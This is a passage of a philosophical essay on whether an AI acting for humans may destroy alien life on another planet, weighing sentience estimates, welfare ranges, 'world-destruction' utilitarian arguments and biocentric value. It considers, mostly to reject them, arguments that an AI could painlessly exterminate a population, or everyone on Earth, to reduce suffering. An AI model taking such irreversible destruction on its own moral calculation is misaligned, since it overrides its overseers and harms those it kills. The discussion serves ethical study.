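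Schwitzgebel and Pober extend the argument to simpler creatures. If we are justified in regarding a kind of animal on Earth as conscious, we should presume that similarly complex aliens are conscious too. Someone who is unsure whether crabs are conscious should therefore be about equally unsure about a mat that behaves like a crab. In a later Nautilus interview about the argument, sophisticated behaviour was described as probably sufficient for attributing consciousness but not necessary. For a jellyfish, merely having neurons might be enough.

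### Turning suffering into a number

Suppose the AI concludes that the mats probably do feel pain. To compare their suffering with a human benefit, it needs some idea of how much there is. The usual method is to multiply:

*expected suffering = number of creatures × probability of sentience × welfare range × intensity × duration*

A creature's *welfare range* is the distance between the best and worst states it can feel, usually expressed as a fraction of a human's range. *Intensity* is how close the creature is to its own worst state. *Moral weight* is how much a creature's welfare counts compared with others'. The method used here counts equal amounts of welfare equally, so a creature's moral weight depends on its welfare range.

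Rethink Priorities illustrates this with hens. Suppose that a chicken's welfare range is 10% of a human's, and that a hen is half as badly off as it could be in a conventional cage and a quarter as badly off as it could be in a cage-free barn. Moving the hen to the barn then improves its life by 25% of the bad half of its range. 10% of 25% is 0.025, so a year in the barn instead of the cage does as much good as adding 0.025 years of healthy human life.

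The 10% in this example is hypothetical. The group's actual estimates for eleven farmed species include the following, on a scale where a human is 1.

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

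These figures already include the probability that the animal is sentient, so multiplying them by that probability again would count the doubt twice. They compare how intense the animals' feelings can be at a given moment, and a human usually lives much longer than a chicken, so the figures don't mean that three chickens are worth one person.

Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, so the researchers estimated it from traits that might go with more intense feelings. They used theories of what pleasure and pain are for to list more than a hundred such traits, including anxiety-like behaviour, parental care and the ability to unlearn a habit. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species and combined the results in several models. They then adjusted for the probability that each animal is sentient and for how fast it might experience time,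 which they estimated from the speed at which a flickering light begins to look steady to it.

The estimates are very uncertain, and the estimate for a shrimp ranges from zero to more than a human's. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that the main model counts a trait as either present or absent, so a shrimp and a bonobo both count as social although the bonobo's social life is far more complex. Brobin also suspects that a list of 5,000 traits would favour clever animals much more than a short list does. Bob Fischer, who led the project, agreed with these criticisms in a reply. He called the models toy models that nobody should trust on their own, but said the alternatives deserve low confidence too.

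Most of the steps fail on the alien planet. The researchers treated missing evidence about an animal as evidence against it, so by their rules the mats would score close to zero because nobody had studied them. The traits on the list come from animals on Earth, and some, such as parental care, mean little in a species that reproduces by tearing itself in half. Some of the models use neuron counts, but the mats have no neurons. They also have no eyes, so they can't be tested on whether they see a light flicker.

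Fischer also argues more generally that we should expect small differences between species, because we shouldn't assume differences we can't justify. This argument works fairly well for pigs, since human abilities have precursors in other animals and it isn't clear that being better at algebra makes a toothache worse. The group gave a 65% chance that the welfare ranges of humans and the other vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of each other, assuming that those animals are sentient and that welfare consists only of good and bad feelings. The argument has less support for the mats, because they don't share our ancestry. We should therefore be much less certain about their welfare range, which could be tiny but could equally be larger than ours.

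### A worked example

Suppose there are a trillion mats (10<sup>12</sup>), with a 0.1 probability of being sentient and, if they are, a welfare range of 0.01. Multiplying these gives

10<sup>12</sup> × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10<sup>9</sup>

or a billion human equivalents. If every mat were in its worst possible state, the expected suffering would equal that of a billion humans in theirs. If the mats were only a tenth of the way to their worst state, and for a single day, the total would be 10<sup>9</sup> × 0.1 × 1/365, or about 274,000 human years of the worst suffering.

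| What changes | Number | Probability | Range | Human equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 billion |
| Fewer mats | 10<sup>6</sup> | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Sentience very unlikely | 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 million |
| Feelings much fainter | 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 million |
| Feelings as strong as a human's | 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.1 | 1 | 100 billion |

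A tenfold mistake in any of the three numbers changes the total tenfold. If each could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the total could be anywhere from a million to a trillion. The AI can count the mats from orbit, so most of the uncertainty is about the other two numbers, which are also the ones people can most easily adjust to get the answer they want.

The result also depends on whether the AI uses means or medians. It needs means to calculate an expected total by multiplying, but the best-known estimates are medians. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a technical document behind the animal estimates, gives one version in which the median for shrimp is 0.029 and the mean is 0.19, more than six times as high. The mean is higher because of the small chance that shrimp feel things very intensely.

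The billion is an average of two very different possibilities. The mats all have the same biology, so probably either all of them are sentient or none are. The AI faces a 90% chance that nothing on the planet can suffer and a 10% chance that the mats' suffering counts as much as that of ten billion humans. An insurer of a million houses can rely on the average, because only a few will burn down in any year. The AI has only one planet, so if it destroys the mats and they turn out to have been sentient, no other cases will make up for the mistake.

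### Whether a different chemistry makes suffering count for less

A different chemistry may make it less likely that an alien feels anything, and it may be a reason to think that the alien's feelings are fainter or stronger than ours. But once we suppose that an alien suffers exactly as much as a human, for exactly as long, its chemistry gives us no further reason to count its suffering for less. Reducing the weight again would count the same doubt twice, because we already considered chemistry when we estimated how much the alien suffers.

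A woman whose every molecule was the mirror image of the usual one couldn't digest our food, and most of our medicines wouldn't work on her. But if she had a toothache as bad as any of ours, hardly anyone would say it mattered only half as much because her proteins twist the other way. The case of the mats differs in the evidence, which leaves us much less sure what they feel.

Some philosophers, such as Kagan, think equal suffering can count unequally. But Kagan ranks beings by their minds, not their materials, so a silicon-based person would get the same extra weight as a carbon-based one. Rethink Priorities finds ranking by minds very hard to defend, and ranking by chemistry would be even harder to defend.

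### Suffering that humans cannot imagine

The mats might also suffer in ways that humans would not recognise. Perhaps each mat keeps in touch with its neighbours through faint currents in the rock, and losing contact is worse for it than any burn. An AI that looked only for wounds would miss this suffering, and might even cause it by gently moving a mat to a clean tank for observation. The AI could also make the opposite mistake and see agony where there is none, since a mat tearing itself in half to reproduce might feel intense pleasure.

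Our failure to imagine a kind of suffering is no reason to discount it. People born unable to feel pain know about it only from what others say and do, but they would be wrong to conclude that a friend's broken leg doesn't matter. We would be in a similar position with the mats, except that the mats can't tell us whether they suffer.

Strangeness doesn't make suffering count for more either. Rethink Priorities notes that humans seem to have a much greater variety of feelings than other animals, but that if only good and bad feelings matter, their intensity is probably important rather than their variety. So the loneliness of a mat cut off from the rock should count according to how bad it is for the mat.

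An alien's suffering could be far worse than a human's, because nothing limits its welfare range to that of a human. Even two creatures with ranges of the same size could differ in how much they can suffer, since a range of 10 could run from –5 to 5 or from –9 to 1. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that a sentient mat's range is a thousand times a human's. That possibility alone adds 10 to the average, which is a thousand times the 0.01 in the worked example. The total then rises from a billion human equivalents to about a trillion. Almost all of that total comes from a guess about something nobody can imagine, and it is hard to believe that an AI should decide the fate of a planet that way.

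### Precaution and very small probabilities

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch proposes a way to make decisions without first settling how likely sentience is. He calls a creature a *sentience candidate* if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and if we know enough about the creature to work out what might harm it and how to prevent this. He argues that we should take precautions for such creatures in proportion to the risk. If the evidence is too weak to make a creature a candidate but further research could change that, he treats it as a priority for investigation.

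Precaution of this kind has already affected policy. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* gives the example of the United Kingdom's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022, which covers octopuses and lobsters although nobody has proved that they feel pain. Bradley and Saad (2025) adopt a similar standard for AI systems in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They think an AI system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests.

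If the mats make trade-offs and seek relief from injury, they are surely sentience candidates. Birch would have panels of ordinary citizens hear from experts and then decide which precautions are proportionate. This is a sensible way to decide how to treat lobsters in a country where many people want them treated well. It would protect the mats less reliably, because the panels would consist of humans who don't care about the mats and would gain from their destruction.

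A critic might say that if we take unlikely suffering seriously, it will dominate every decision. Earth has roughly 10<sup>30</sup> microbes. Suppose microbes have a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient and, if they are, a welfare range a millionth of ours. The expected total is still 10<sup>18</sup> human equivalents, more than a hundred million times the human population. Every decision about medicine or farming would then depend mainly on how it affected bacteria. The forum post *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* makes this kind of calculation using the assumptions behind the animal welfare ranges. It finds that effects on microorganisms are much larger than effects on nematodes, which are much larger than effects on humans and farmed animals. But the post also reports that Fischer doesn't think the method applies to such simple organisms.

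Birch's test avoids this result because it requires evidence that suffering is a realistic possibility. Nothing microbes do provides that evidence, so they aren't candidates, however many there are. The drawback, as with any threshold, is that a single creature just above it would get some precautions while a trillion just below it would get none. Making the creatures below it a priority for investigation helps, since the AI would at least have to study them before doing anything irreversible.

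The one in a million figure was also arbitrary. One in 10<sup>30</sup> would have been just as justified, and the microbes would then have counted for almost nothing in the calculation. Nor does anyone know whether a sentient microbe's life would be good or bad, so we can't infer from the huge number whether to kill microbes or protect them. These replies don't remove the problem altogether. If the AI thought the microbes' lives were even slightly more likely to be good than bad, multiplying that small difference by 10<sup>18</sup> could still give an enormous result. Anyone who thinks we should always maximise expected welfare has to accept such results or explain why very small probabilities are an exception.

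But the defender of the AI can't use this problem to dismiss the mats, because a one-in-ten chance is not tiny. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. The AI could also take easy precautions, such as studying the mats for a century or taking its materials from a dead planet first. If it went ahead without checking and the mats turned out to feel nothing, it might still have acted wrongly. Bradley and Saad observe that someone can do wrong by taking an undue moral risk even when, by luck, nobody is harmed.

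## The argument that destroying the aliens ends their suffering

A defender of the AI can turn the aliens' suffering into a reason for destroying them, and say that a quick, painless end is a kindness. The full argument has five premises:

1. The aliens' lives, taken together, contain more bad than good.
2. Destroying the planet painlessly would prevent the bad that is still to come.
3. The destruction would not cost anything of greater worth.
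4. No better remedy exists.
5. An act that prevents more harm than it does is permissible.

The argument applies only to the animal-like B aliens and the intelligent C aliens, since the others don't suffer.

The economists Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, mention writers who make a similar argument about Earth, that the suffering of wild animals can justify destroying their habitats.

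### Whether the bad outweighs the good

Most wild animals die very young. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, quotes an estimate that a lioness might have 20 cubs in her lifetime, a mouse 1,000 young, a trout 20,000 and a cod a million or more. In a stable population, only about two of a pair's young survive to breed. The others starve, die of disease or get eaten, often within days of hatching.

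Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, proposed a science of animals' well-being, which he defined as enjoyment minus suffering. He argued that animals that die before mating probably suffer more than they enjoy, and supported this with a model of how feelings evolve. In the model, enjoyment rewards success and suffering punishes failure, but both take resources to produce. If eight animals fail for every one that breeds, a species uses resources on suffering eight times as often as on enjoyment. Natural selection should therefore make each failure hurt less than each success pleases. But Ng thought this difference would be too small to make up for the number of failures, and concluded that nature contains more suffering than enjoyment.

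In 2019 Groff and Ng found a mistake in this reasoning. Suppose that *C* units of resources produce *C<sup>a</sup>* units of feeling, where *a* is between 0 and 1, so that each extra unit of resources adds less feeling than the one before. With *n* failures for every success, one more unit spent on the suffering of each failing animal costs *n* units in total. Selection should therefore stop increasing suffering at the point where that unit adds *n* times as much feeling as a unit spent on enjoyment. If *E* is the enjoyment of each successful animal and *S* is the suffering of each failing one, this gives

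*E* = *n<sup>a/(1−a)</sup>* × *S*

while the total suffering of the *n* failing animals is *n* × *S*. With eight failures for every success, the results are as follows.

| Value of *a* | Enjoyment of the one that succeeds | Suffering of the eight that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2*S* | 8*S* |
| 1/2 | 8*S* | 8*S* |
| 3/4 | 512*S* | 8*S* |

Ng assumed only that returns diminish, which is true in all three rows. His conclusion requires them to diminish faster than in the middle row, and nobody has measured whether they do. We therefore can't conclude from the model whether suffering or enjoyment predominates. *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer* (Groff 2019) adds that the correction doesn't show that enjoyment predominates, but matters because so many writings rely on the 1995 result.

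A simple example shows how much the badness of an early death matters. Suppose a B species lays 1,000 eggs. Of the hatchlings, 998 suffer for one day and die, and the other two live for 1,000 good days each. Together they have 2,000 good days and 998 bad ones.

| How bad a day of dying is, if a good day counts as 1 | Total for the brood |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1,501 |
| 1 | +1,002 |
| 2 | +4 |
| 3 | −994 |
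| 10 | −7,980 |

The total becomes negative when a day of dying is slightly more than twice as bad as a good day is good. If the hatchlings died within an hour, a day of dying would have to be about 48 times as bad. If they took a day to die but only one in ten could feel anything yet, it would have to be about 20 times as bad. Mogensen takes seriously the possibility that the young of the animals with the most offspring are barely conscious when they die, in which case their lives might be only slightly bad.

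It is hard to say which row of the table is correct, even for animals on Earth. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, reports two experts' ratings of the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. For chickens raised for meat, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave 3 and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields gave −8. If experts disagree this much about chickens, an AI is unlikely to have a reliable figure for creatures it has only just discovered.

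*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a draft paper from 2025, finds some support for a happier view of nature in recent work by the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit, among others, but concludes that this work justifies uncertainty at most. The paper also gives a reason for pessimism that might apply to any planet where life evolved. Punishment seems to guide behaviour better than reward, so natural selection should favour pain. Missing a reward is also frustrating, while escaping a punishment usually brings little pleasure.

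The first premise could therefore be true of the B aliens, but the AI would have to study them to show this, because it can't infer it from the number that die young. The C aliens can also describe their own lives. Knutsson cites the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that people are biased towards thinking their lives are better than they are, and the C aliens might have the same bias. But if they say they are glad to be alive, the AI needs much better evidence than a general theory of bias before it overrules them.

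### Whose suffering the destruction would prevent

Destroying the aliens might harm most of those alive at the time, even though the defender calls it a kindness to them. Suppose one brood of 1,000 hatches each day on the planet in the example. On any given day, there are 998 dying hatchlings and 2,000 adults living good lives. An AI that killed them all would spare each dying hatchling at most a day of suffering, but it would also deprive the adults of an average of about 500 good days each, or about a million in total.

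Even if a day of dying is ten times as bad as a good day is good, the AI would prevent suffering equivalent to only 9,980 good days among the aliens now alive. Almost all the benefit comes from preventing future broods from hatching. Each of those broods would have had a total of −7,980, so the benefit would make up for the present aliens' loss after about 124 days. Someone who cares only about the total would then approve of the destruction. But the aliens who never hatch won't exist to benefit from it, and the adults it kills had nothing wrong with them.

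The second premise also depends on what humans do with the planet. If they use its energy to support more people, farmed animals or digital minds that can feel, some of those will suffer too. Knutsson makes a similar point that an AI that kills everyone on Earth might then spread through space and create vastly more sentient beings, so killing everyone is a poor plan for anybody who wants to minimise suffering. The defender of the AI must therefore count the suffering that humans would add as well as the suffering the AI would prevent.

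### Whether happiness can make up for suffering

The third premise is easiest to accept for a negative utilitarian, who thinks that an act is right if it leaves the least suffering. On this view, the adults' million good days do not count. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart raised what became the standard objection, imagining a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Negative utilitarianism seems to require the ruler to use it, which makes him a "benevolent world-exploder". According to Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published a version of the objection in 1955, against his own theory that no amount of good can counterbalance some evils.

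Williams reaches a similar result in *The Human Prejudice* by taking literally the ideal observer that some philosophers use to explain impartial morality, who takes on everybody's suffering equally. As Grau explains, Williams thinks this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would want to "annihilate the planet". He thinks this shows that such an observer is a bad guide to how anyone should live, because people have to limit how much suffering they take on to stay sane, and he doesn't recommend destroying even a planet of strangers.

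Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would also share everybody's happiness. Singer says he has never been a negative utilitarian, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who counted pleasures as well as pains to want the planet destroyed. Savulescu says the observer would destroy the planet only if suffering outweighed happiness and life was not worth living for everyone or for the majority. Such an observer may spare Earth, but both of Savulescu's conditions could be true of the B aliens. If a day of dying is ten times as bad as a good day is good, suffering outweighs happiness on their planet and 998 lives in every 1,000 are not worth living.

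Grau doubts that happiness would be much comfort to the observer. He compares Williams's thought with a scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, where Ivan asks his brother whether he would create a world of happy people if it required torturing one small child to death, and his brother says no. Grau admits that refusing to create such a world is different from destroying one that already exists. This matters here because the AI would have to kill the happy people too.

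Knutsson thinks traditional utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering equally, cannot fairly use Smart's objection against negative utilitarians. He sets out five "elimination arguments" of the same kind, two against negative utilitarianism and three against traditional utilitarianism.

| Argument | The situation | Which theory makes the killing right? |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Someone can painlessly kill every human or every sentient being on Earth | Negative |
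| Paradise with Suffering | The world is a paradise, but some suffering would remain, perhaps mild and brief | Negative |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | The future would contain more suffering than happiness | Traditional |
| Suboptimal Earth | Someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total well-being is greater, perhaps only slightly | Traditional |
| Suboptimal Paradise | The world is a paradise without suffering, but replacements would have slightly more well-being in total | Traditional |

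J. J. C. Smart, R. N. Smart's brother, thought a traditional utilitarian would want to destroy the world only if he believed, like Schopenhauer, that most sentient beings are more miserable than happy. Knutsson answers that the theory could favor destroying the world even if those now alive are not miserable, because it also counts everyone who would live later. The planet with 2,000 contented adults is an example.

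Replacement cases are worse for the aliens. Suppose a C civilisation is thriving, but the AI could use its planet's energy to support humans with slightly more well-being in total. The first premise of our argument would be false, since the aliens' lives are good, and counting their happiness would rule out killing them only to end their suffering. But traditional utilitarianism would still make it right to kill and replace them if the AI had no better option.

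Knutsson finds these results more objectionable than those of negative utilitarianism. People accept some killing to prevent something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, but killing to make room for greater happiness seems much harder to justify. He also doubts that anybody's well-being is ever positive. He says that his best moments have mostly felt like relief and that he has never had an experience he would describe as above neutral. Many people would describe their lives differently, and few would accept his experience as a reason for an AI to kill them.

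His more modest main conclusion is that elimination arguments are no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. This seems correct, but it does little to help defend the AI. If both theories permit killing a whole population whenever doing so produces a better sum of well-being, people who reject that implication have reason to doubt that sums of well-being are all that matters.

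Someone could also hold that happiness counts, but that some lives are so terrible that no amount of happiness for others makes up for them. Mogensen shows that this view follows from two claims many people find plausible. The first is that enough lives of torture, say ten billion, are worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of happy ones.

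If the claim about torture is true, even one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Otherwise, one tortured life might be no worse than 1,000 slightly bad ones, and ten billion tortured lives would then be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the claim. Now take any number of happy lives. Some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh them, and a single tortured life is worse than all of those. So one tortured life outweighs any amount of happiness. (The proof also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the comparison.)

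If this is correct, it would be better for a C civilisation to have no future than for it to include one tortured life, even if everyone else were blissful. Mogensen doesn't ask readers to accept this. One way to avoid this conclusion is to hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh them. A few thousand C aliens with wonderful lives could then make up for countless hatchlings that die before they feel much. He also points out that a ranking of outcomes from better to worse doesn't by itself determine what anyone ought to do.

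### Relief instead of destruction

Even if all the earlier premises are true, the AI may be able to help the aliens without killing them. On the planet with daily broods, most of the harm comes from eggs that produce doomed hatchlings. If the AI altered the species so that each brood had two eggs instead of 1,000, and both young survived, each brood would have 2,000 good days and no bad ones. Destroying the aliens would bring the total for each future brood to zero, so altering them would be better by the defender's own measure.

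The defender might reply that it is easier to destroy a planet than to repair it. For example, removing predators could leave their prey to overrun the planet and starve. Ng thought that research could eventually show how to raise animals' welfare without reducing their numbers, but he also favoured "extreme caution" about disturbing the biosphere. An AI that can kill a trillion creatures painlessly must either know a lot about what hurts them or kill them too fast for them to feel pain. If it knows what hurts them, it already has much of the knowledge it needs to relieve their pain. If it only kills them quickly, it may have to spend centuries learning how to help them, but it could start with a small area, such as one pond.

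Several writers have proposed remedies of this kind for Earth. The reading list *Welfare biology* includes a 2016 essay by the philosopher David Pearce on reducing suffering with gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Groff and Ng report that the economist Tyler Cowen favours modest steps to limit predators, such as not reintroducing them. They also report that McMahan thinks people of good will should hope that predatory species gradually die out. McMahan's proposal would also end whole species, but a species can die out gradually through fewer births, without anyone killing the animals already alive.

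Relief is harder when the aliens think their suffering is good. In *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, the first chapter of Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), human explorers meet such a species, crystalline creatures that have about a hundred children each and eat nearly all of them. The children can talk, and they scream as the adults eat them. The practice began because there was too little food for all the children, but the adults came to regard it as the central act of morality, and their word for "good" means "to eat children". They therefore refused to use later technology that would have let them have only one child each.

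An AI that destroyed this species to save the children would kill the children too. It could instead take the children somewhere safe or prevent the adults from having more than one child. The adults would object fiercely, but nobody needs a parent's consent to stop the parent from eating a child who is begging to live.

Later in the story, a more advanced species proposes to end suffering by altering everyone. The baby-eaters would eat their young before the young became conscious, and humans would lose the capacity for pain. Some of the humans find this so horrible that, in one of the two endings, they blow up a star that people live around to cut off the route to the rest of humanity. A C civilisation might feel the same about an AI that altered its members' minds without asking. But the AI could let each member decide whether to accept a treatment, and those who refused would still be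 alive to change their minds.

Pearce uses the term "cosmic rescue missions" for journeys to help suffering creatures on other planets. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argues that such missions are unlikely, which is a good reason not to count on distant aliens being rescued. In our case, though, the AI has already made the journey. If it doesn't help, that is probably because humans want the energy more than they want to help the aliens.

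The defender could then make the weaker claim that if humans won't pay for relief, destroying the aliens is at least kinder than leaving them to suffer. Suppose a man owns a dog with a painful disease that a vet could cure, but he refuses to pay and shoots the dog. The dog may be better off than if he had left it in agony, but he still treated it badly, because he could have had it cured. The AI's makers would be in a similar position, except that they don't own the aliens.

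### Whether preventing more harm makes the killing permissible

The euthanasia analogy is probably the best support for the fifth premise. When a vet puts down a dog with an incurable, painful disease, the dog's death prevents more harm than it causes, and most people think the vet acts rightly. If some B aliens were in the same condition, the AI could do the same for them.

But the vet examines each dog and kills only those that would be better off dead. Nobody would let a vet kill every dog in the country just because most puppies were sick. On the alien planet, killing everyone means killing the 2,000 healthy adults for the sake of young that have not yet hatched. This is closer to killing one patient for organs that would save five others. Almost everyone thinks that is wrong, even though it also prevents more harm than it causes. The B aliens may have a weaker claim to life than a human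 patient, so killing them might be easier to justify, but it would not be euthanasia.

For the C aliens, consent matters too. Even people who support euthanasia for humans usually require the patient to ask for it. A patient in severe pain may still want to see a grandchild born, and a doctor who kills her because he expects her remaining months to contain more bad than good has murdered her. If some C aliens want to die, the AI could perhaps help them after making sure they understand the alternatives, but that wouldn't entitle it to kill their neighbours, even painlessly.

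The human wish to live evolved because it helped our ancestors to breed, but we don't think this entitles doctors to ignore what patients want. A C alien's wish to live shouldn't be dismissed as only an instinct if it evolved for the same reason. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* suggests that even wild animals seem to want to avoid death in the vast majority of cases. A B alien may have no idea what death is, but if it struggles to stay alive, that is at least some reason not to kill it.

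Utilitarians often reply that an agent with a firm rule against killing will do more good in the long run than one that calculates each time. They could therefore want the makers to build an AI that would never destroy a planet out of mercy. This would protect the aliens in practice, but Knutsson points out that it doesn't change whether the act is right under utilitarianism. An AI that broke its rule would still have acted rightly if destroying the planet led to a better outcome than sparing it.

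The same argument could justify destroying Earth. A visiting alien AI would find billions of caged hens, enormous numbers of young fish that die soon after hatching, and many people in great pain. If suffering on Earth outweighed happiness, the argument would permit the AI to kill everyone, including happy people. Knutsson mentions a related argument from decision theory, which holds that an agent should treat its own choice as some evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do. An AI that destroys a planet to end suffering should therefore consider it slightly more likely that another AI will do the same to humans.

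The defender may find more support in the ethics of creating life. The scientist Michael Mautner wants to spread life through the galaxy because, as Tomasik explains, he values cellular life of any kind. This could be done by sending microbes to lifeless planets, where they might evolve into animals. O'Brien (2022), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, gives two reasons against it. The results would probably be bad overall, because natural selection would produce a great deal of suffering, as it has on Earth. Creators also have duties to the sentient creatures they bring about, and people who send microbes to a distant planet can't fulfil those duties. In a separate article, O'Brien argues that anyone who causes animals to exist, knowing that they will be harmed, owes them help as a matter of justice.

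The duties of creators have no bearing on whether the AI may destroy a planet that it found but did not create. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* points out that it is wrong to conceive a child with the intention of abandoning it, but that this does not justify killing orphans. If anything, O'Brien's view gives creators a reason to look after the creatures they have made.

O'Brien's claim about bad results is more useful to the defender. If only the total of happiness and suffering matters, a planet with a terrible future is equally bad whether humans are about to seed it or have just discovered it. But a bad total can be a good reason not to create a world without being a good enough reason to kill the inhabitants of one. No one has a life to lose on a planet that hasn't been seeded, whereas on an inhabited planet some creatures may be doing well, and others may be suffering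 but still want to live.

Creating and destroying a world are both hard to undo, which is also a practical reason for caution. In *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, Sivula (2022) thinks that seeding planets could be extremely good or extremely bad, and that humanity should hold off until it knows more about the value of life and the welfare of animals. The AI can't bring the planet back after destroying it, but if it waits, it can still destroy it in a century. If the aliens are suffering, waiting prolongs that suffering, and on a miserable planet the harm would grow every day. The AI could reduce this harm by treating the worst suffering while it studies the rest.

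Humans would also have a conflict of interest in deciding whether to wait, because they would get the planet's energy if the AI concluded that the aliens were better off dead. A vet who wanted a sick dog's kennel for her own dog might be right that the sick dog was beyond help, but its owner would be wise to get a second opinion. We could ask whether the AI would destroy an equally miserable planet that had nothing humans wanted, and whether it would spare a happy planet that had just as much energy. If the answer to either question is no, the aliens' suffering isn't the AI's reason for destroying them.

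## The value of alien organisms and ecosystems apart from feeling

If only feelings matter, the AI destroys nothing of value when it dismantles a planet of microbes, and may even improve the universe when it dismantles one whose animals are mostly miserable. Many people find this hard to believe. They think a living world has value whatever its inhabitants feel, so destroying it is a loss even if that prevents more pain than pleasure.

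People with little else in common may agree that the AI should spare a planet with alien microbes. They could include a biologist who wants to study the microbes, a hiker who likes to leave wild places alone, and a Jain monk who sweeps insects out of his path. The biologist might accept the planet's destruction once she had finished her research, but the monk would never accept it.

### The last man

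In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley (later Sylvan) imagined the last survivor of a worldwide collapse killing every animal and plant he can reach. We can suppose that he does so painlessly. The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment*, a modern retelling, adds microbes. No human will live after him, so he deprives nobody of food, medicine or scenery, yet most people feel that he acts wrongly.

Lamb (2018) explains in *The Last Man* that Routley's target was the principle that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm, which Routley thought was at the core of Western ethics. If "others" means other humans, or if harm requires suffering, the last man obeys the principle, so anyone who condemns him must reject it. Lamb stresses that little else follows. The example doesn't show that trees have rights, or even that living things have value in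 themselves, and it doesn't settle what should replace the principle.

The example also needs some changes before we can apply it to the AI. The last man kills animals, and their deaths may be bad for them because they lose good lives, so we should leave him only plants and microbes to kill. He also gains nothing from the killing. Someone who spends his last months poisoning forests for no reason seems to have something wrong with him, and we might think much the same if he smashed every window in the city. The AI acts without spite and puts the energy to use. A closer comparison would be a last man who cuts down the last wood on Earth to keep warm for one more winter. Few people would condemn him, though some might think he should have burned his furniture first. So the original example shows at most that plants have some value, which could be small.

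Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, reject defining "value" as value to humans, which a defender of the AI might do to avoid the argument. People already understand words such as "moral" and "value", and they don't ordinarily restrict them to human interests. A definition that adds the restriction is an ethical claim, which anyone may reject.

### Whether anything is good or bad for a microbe

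Too much water rots a cactus, which is bad for the cactus in some sense even though it feels nothing. Paul Taylor's *Respect for Nature* (1986) builds an ethics on this sense of "bad for". Taylor argued that every organism is a centre of activity directed at staying alive and reproducing in its own way. Unlike a heap of sand, it therefore has a good of its own, which people can promote or damage even if the organism is aware of nothing.

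Taylor recognised that this doesn't by itself oblige anyone to care about a cactus. He thought people would respect all organisms if they accepted that humans belong to Earth's community of life like any other species, that the members of this community depend on one another, that each organism pursues its own good, and that humans are not superior to the rest. Humans don't belong to the alien planet's community of life or depend on it, so a follower of Taylor would have to rely only on the claims that the aliens pursue their own good and that we are no better than they are.

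In *The value of microorganisms*, the astrobiologist Charles Cockell extends this kind of argument to microbes, basing their intrinsic value on "conation", which roughly means striving. He points out that microbes reproduce, grow in preferred places, and often swim towards food and away from harmful chemicals (as explained in Randolph and McKay, 2011, *Protecting and Expanding the Richness and Diversity of Life*). He thinks these "interests" should inspire a reverence he calls "biorespect".

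Sentientists reply that nothing can be good or bad for a being in the morally important sense unless it can feel. Persson says an organism can move or develop in a certain direction without the result mattering to it. He thinks ethics is about acts that affect others in ways that matter to them, so a creature to which nothing matters has no moral claim.

Machines also have goals in the thin sense. When a reader of his blog proposed goals as the basis of moral standing, Schwitzgebel asked whether a self-driving car or a computer virus would count. A biocentrist can answer that a microbe, unlike a car, did not get its goals from a maker. But then a microbe designed in a laboratory would have no good of its own, even if it matched a natural one molecule for molecule. Sentientists therefore seem right that the AI does not wrong an individual microbe by killing it, though it may destroy something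 valuable.

Peters reaches the opposite conclusion, that all living creatures, on Earth and elsewhere, have intrinsic value. He examines several forms of responsibility ethics, which start from what people are responsible for, and finds them weak because they try to derive what is good from facts about nature. The argument from striving looks open to the same objection. Peters proposes a revised responsibility ethics, based on the fact that only life can experience and appreciate the good. But most living things, as far as anyone knows, experience nothing. His proposal gives a reason to value the animal-like B aliens, and perhaps the conditions that let such creatures evolve. It gives much less reason to value a microbe merely because other living things have experiences.

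Biocentrism also has a practical problem, since people kill microbes whenever they wash their hands. In *Planetary protection*, Cockell accepts that his ethic can only be theoretical for individual microbes. Persson objects that a principle nobody can follow is not an ethical principle. This is a good objection to biocentrism on Earth, but the AI could easily spare every microbe on the alien planet by going somewhere else. Randolph and McKay similarly argue that much of the killing humans do on Earth is necessary for them to survive and flourish, but any killing on other worlds is discretionary because they chose to go there.

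### Ecosystems

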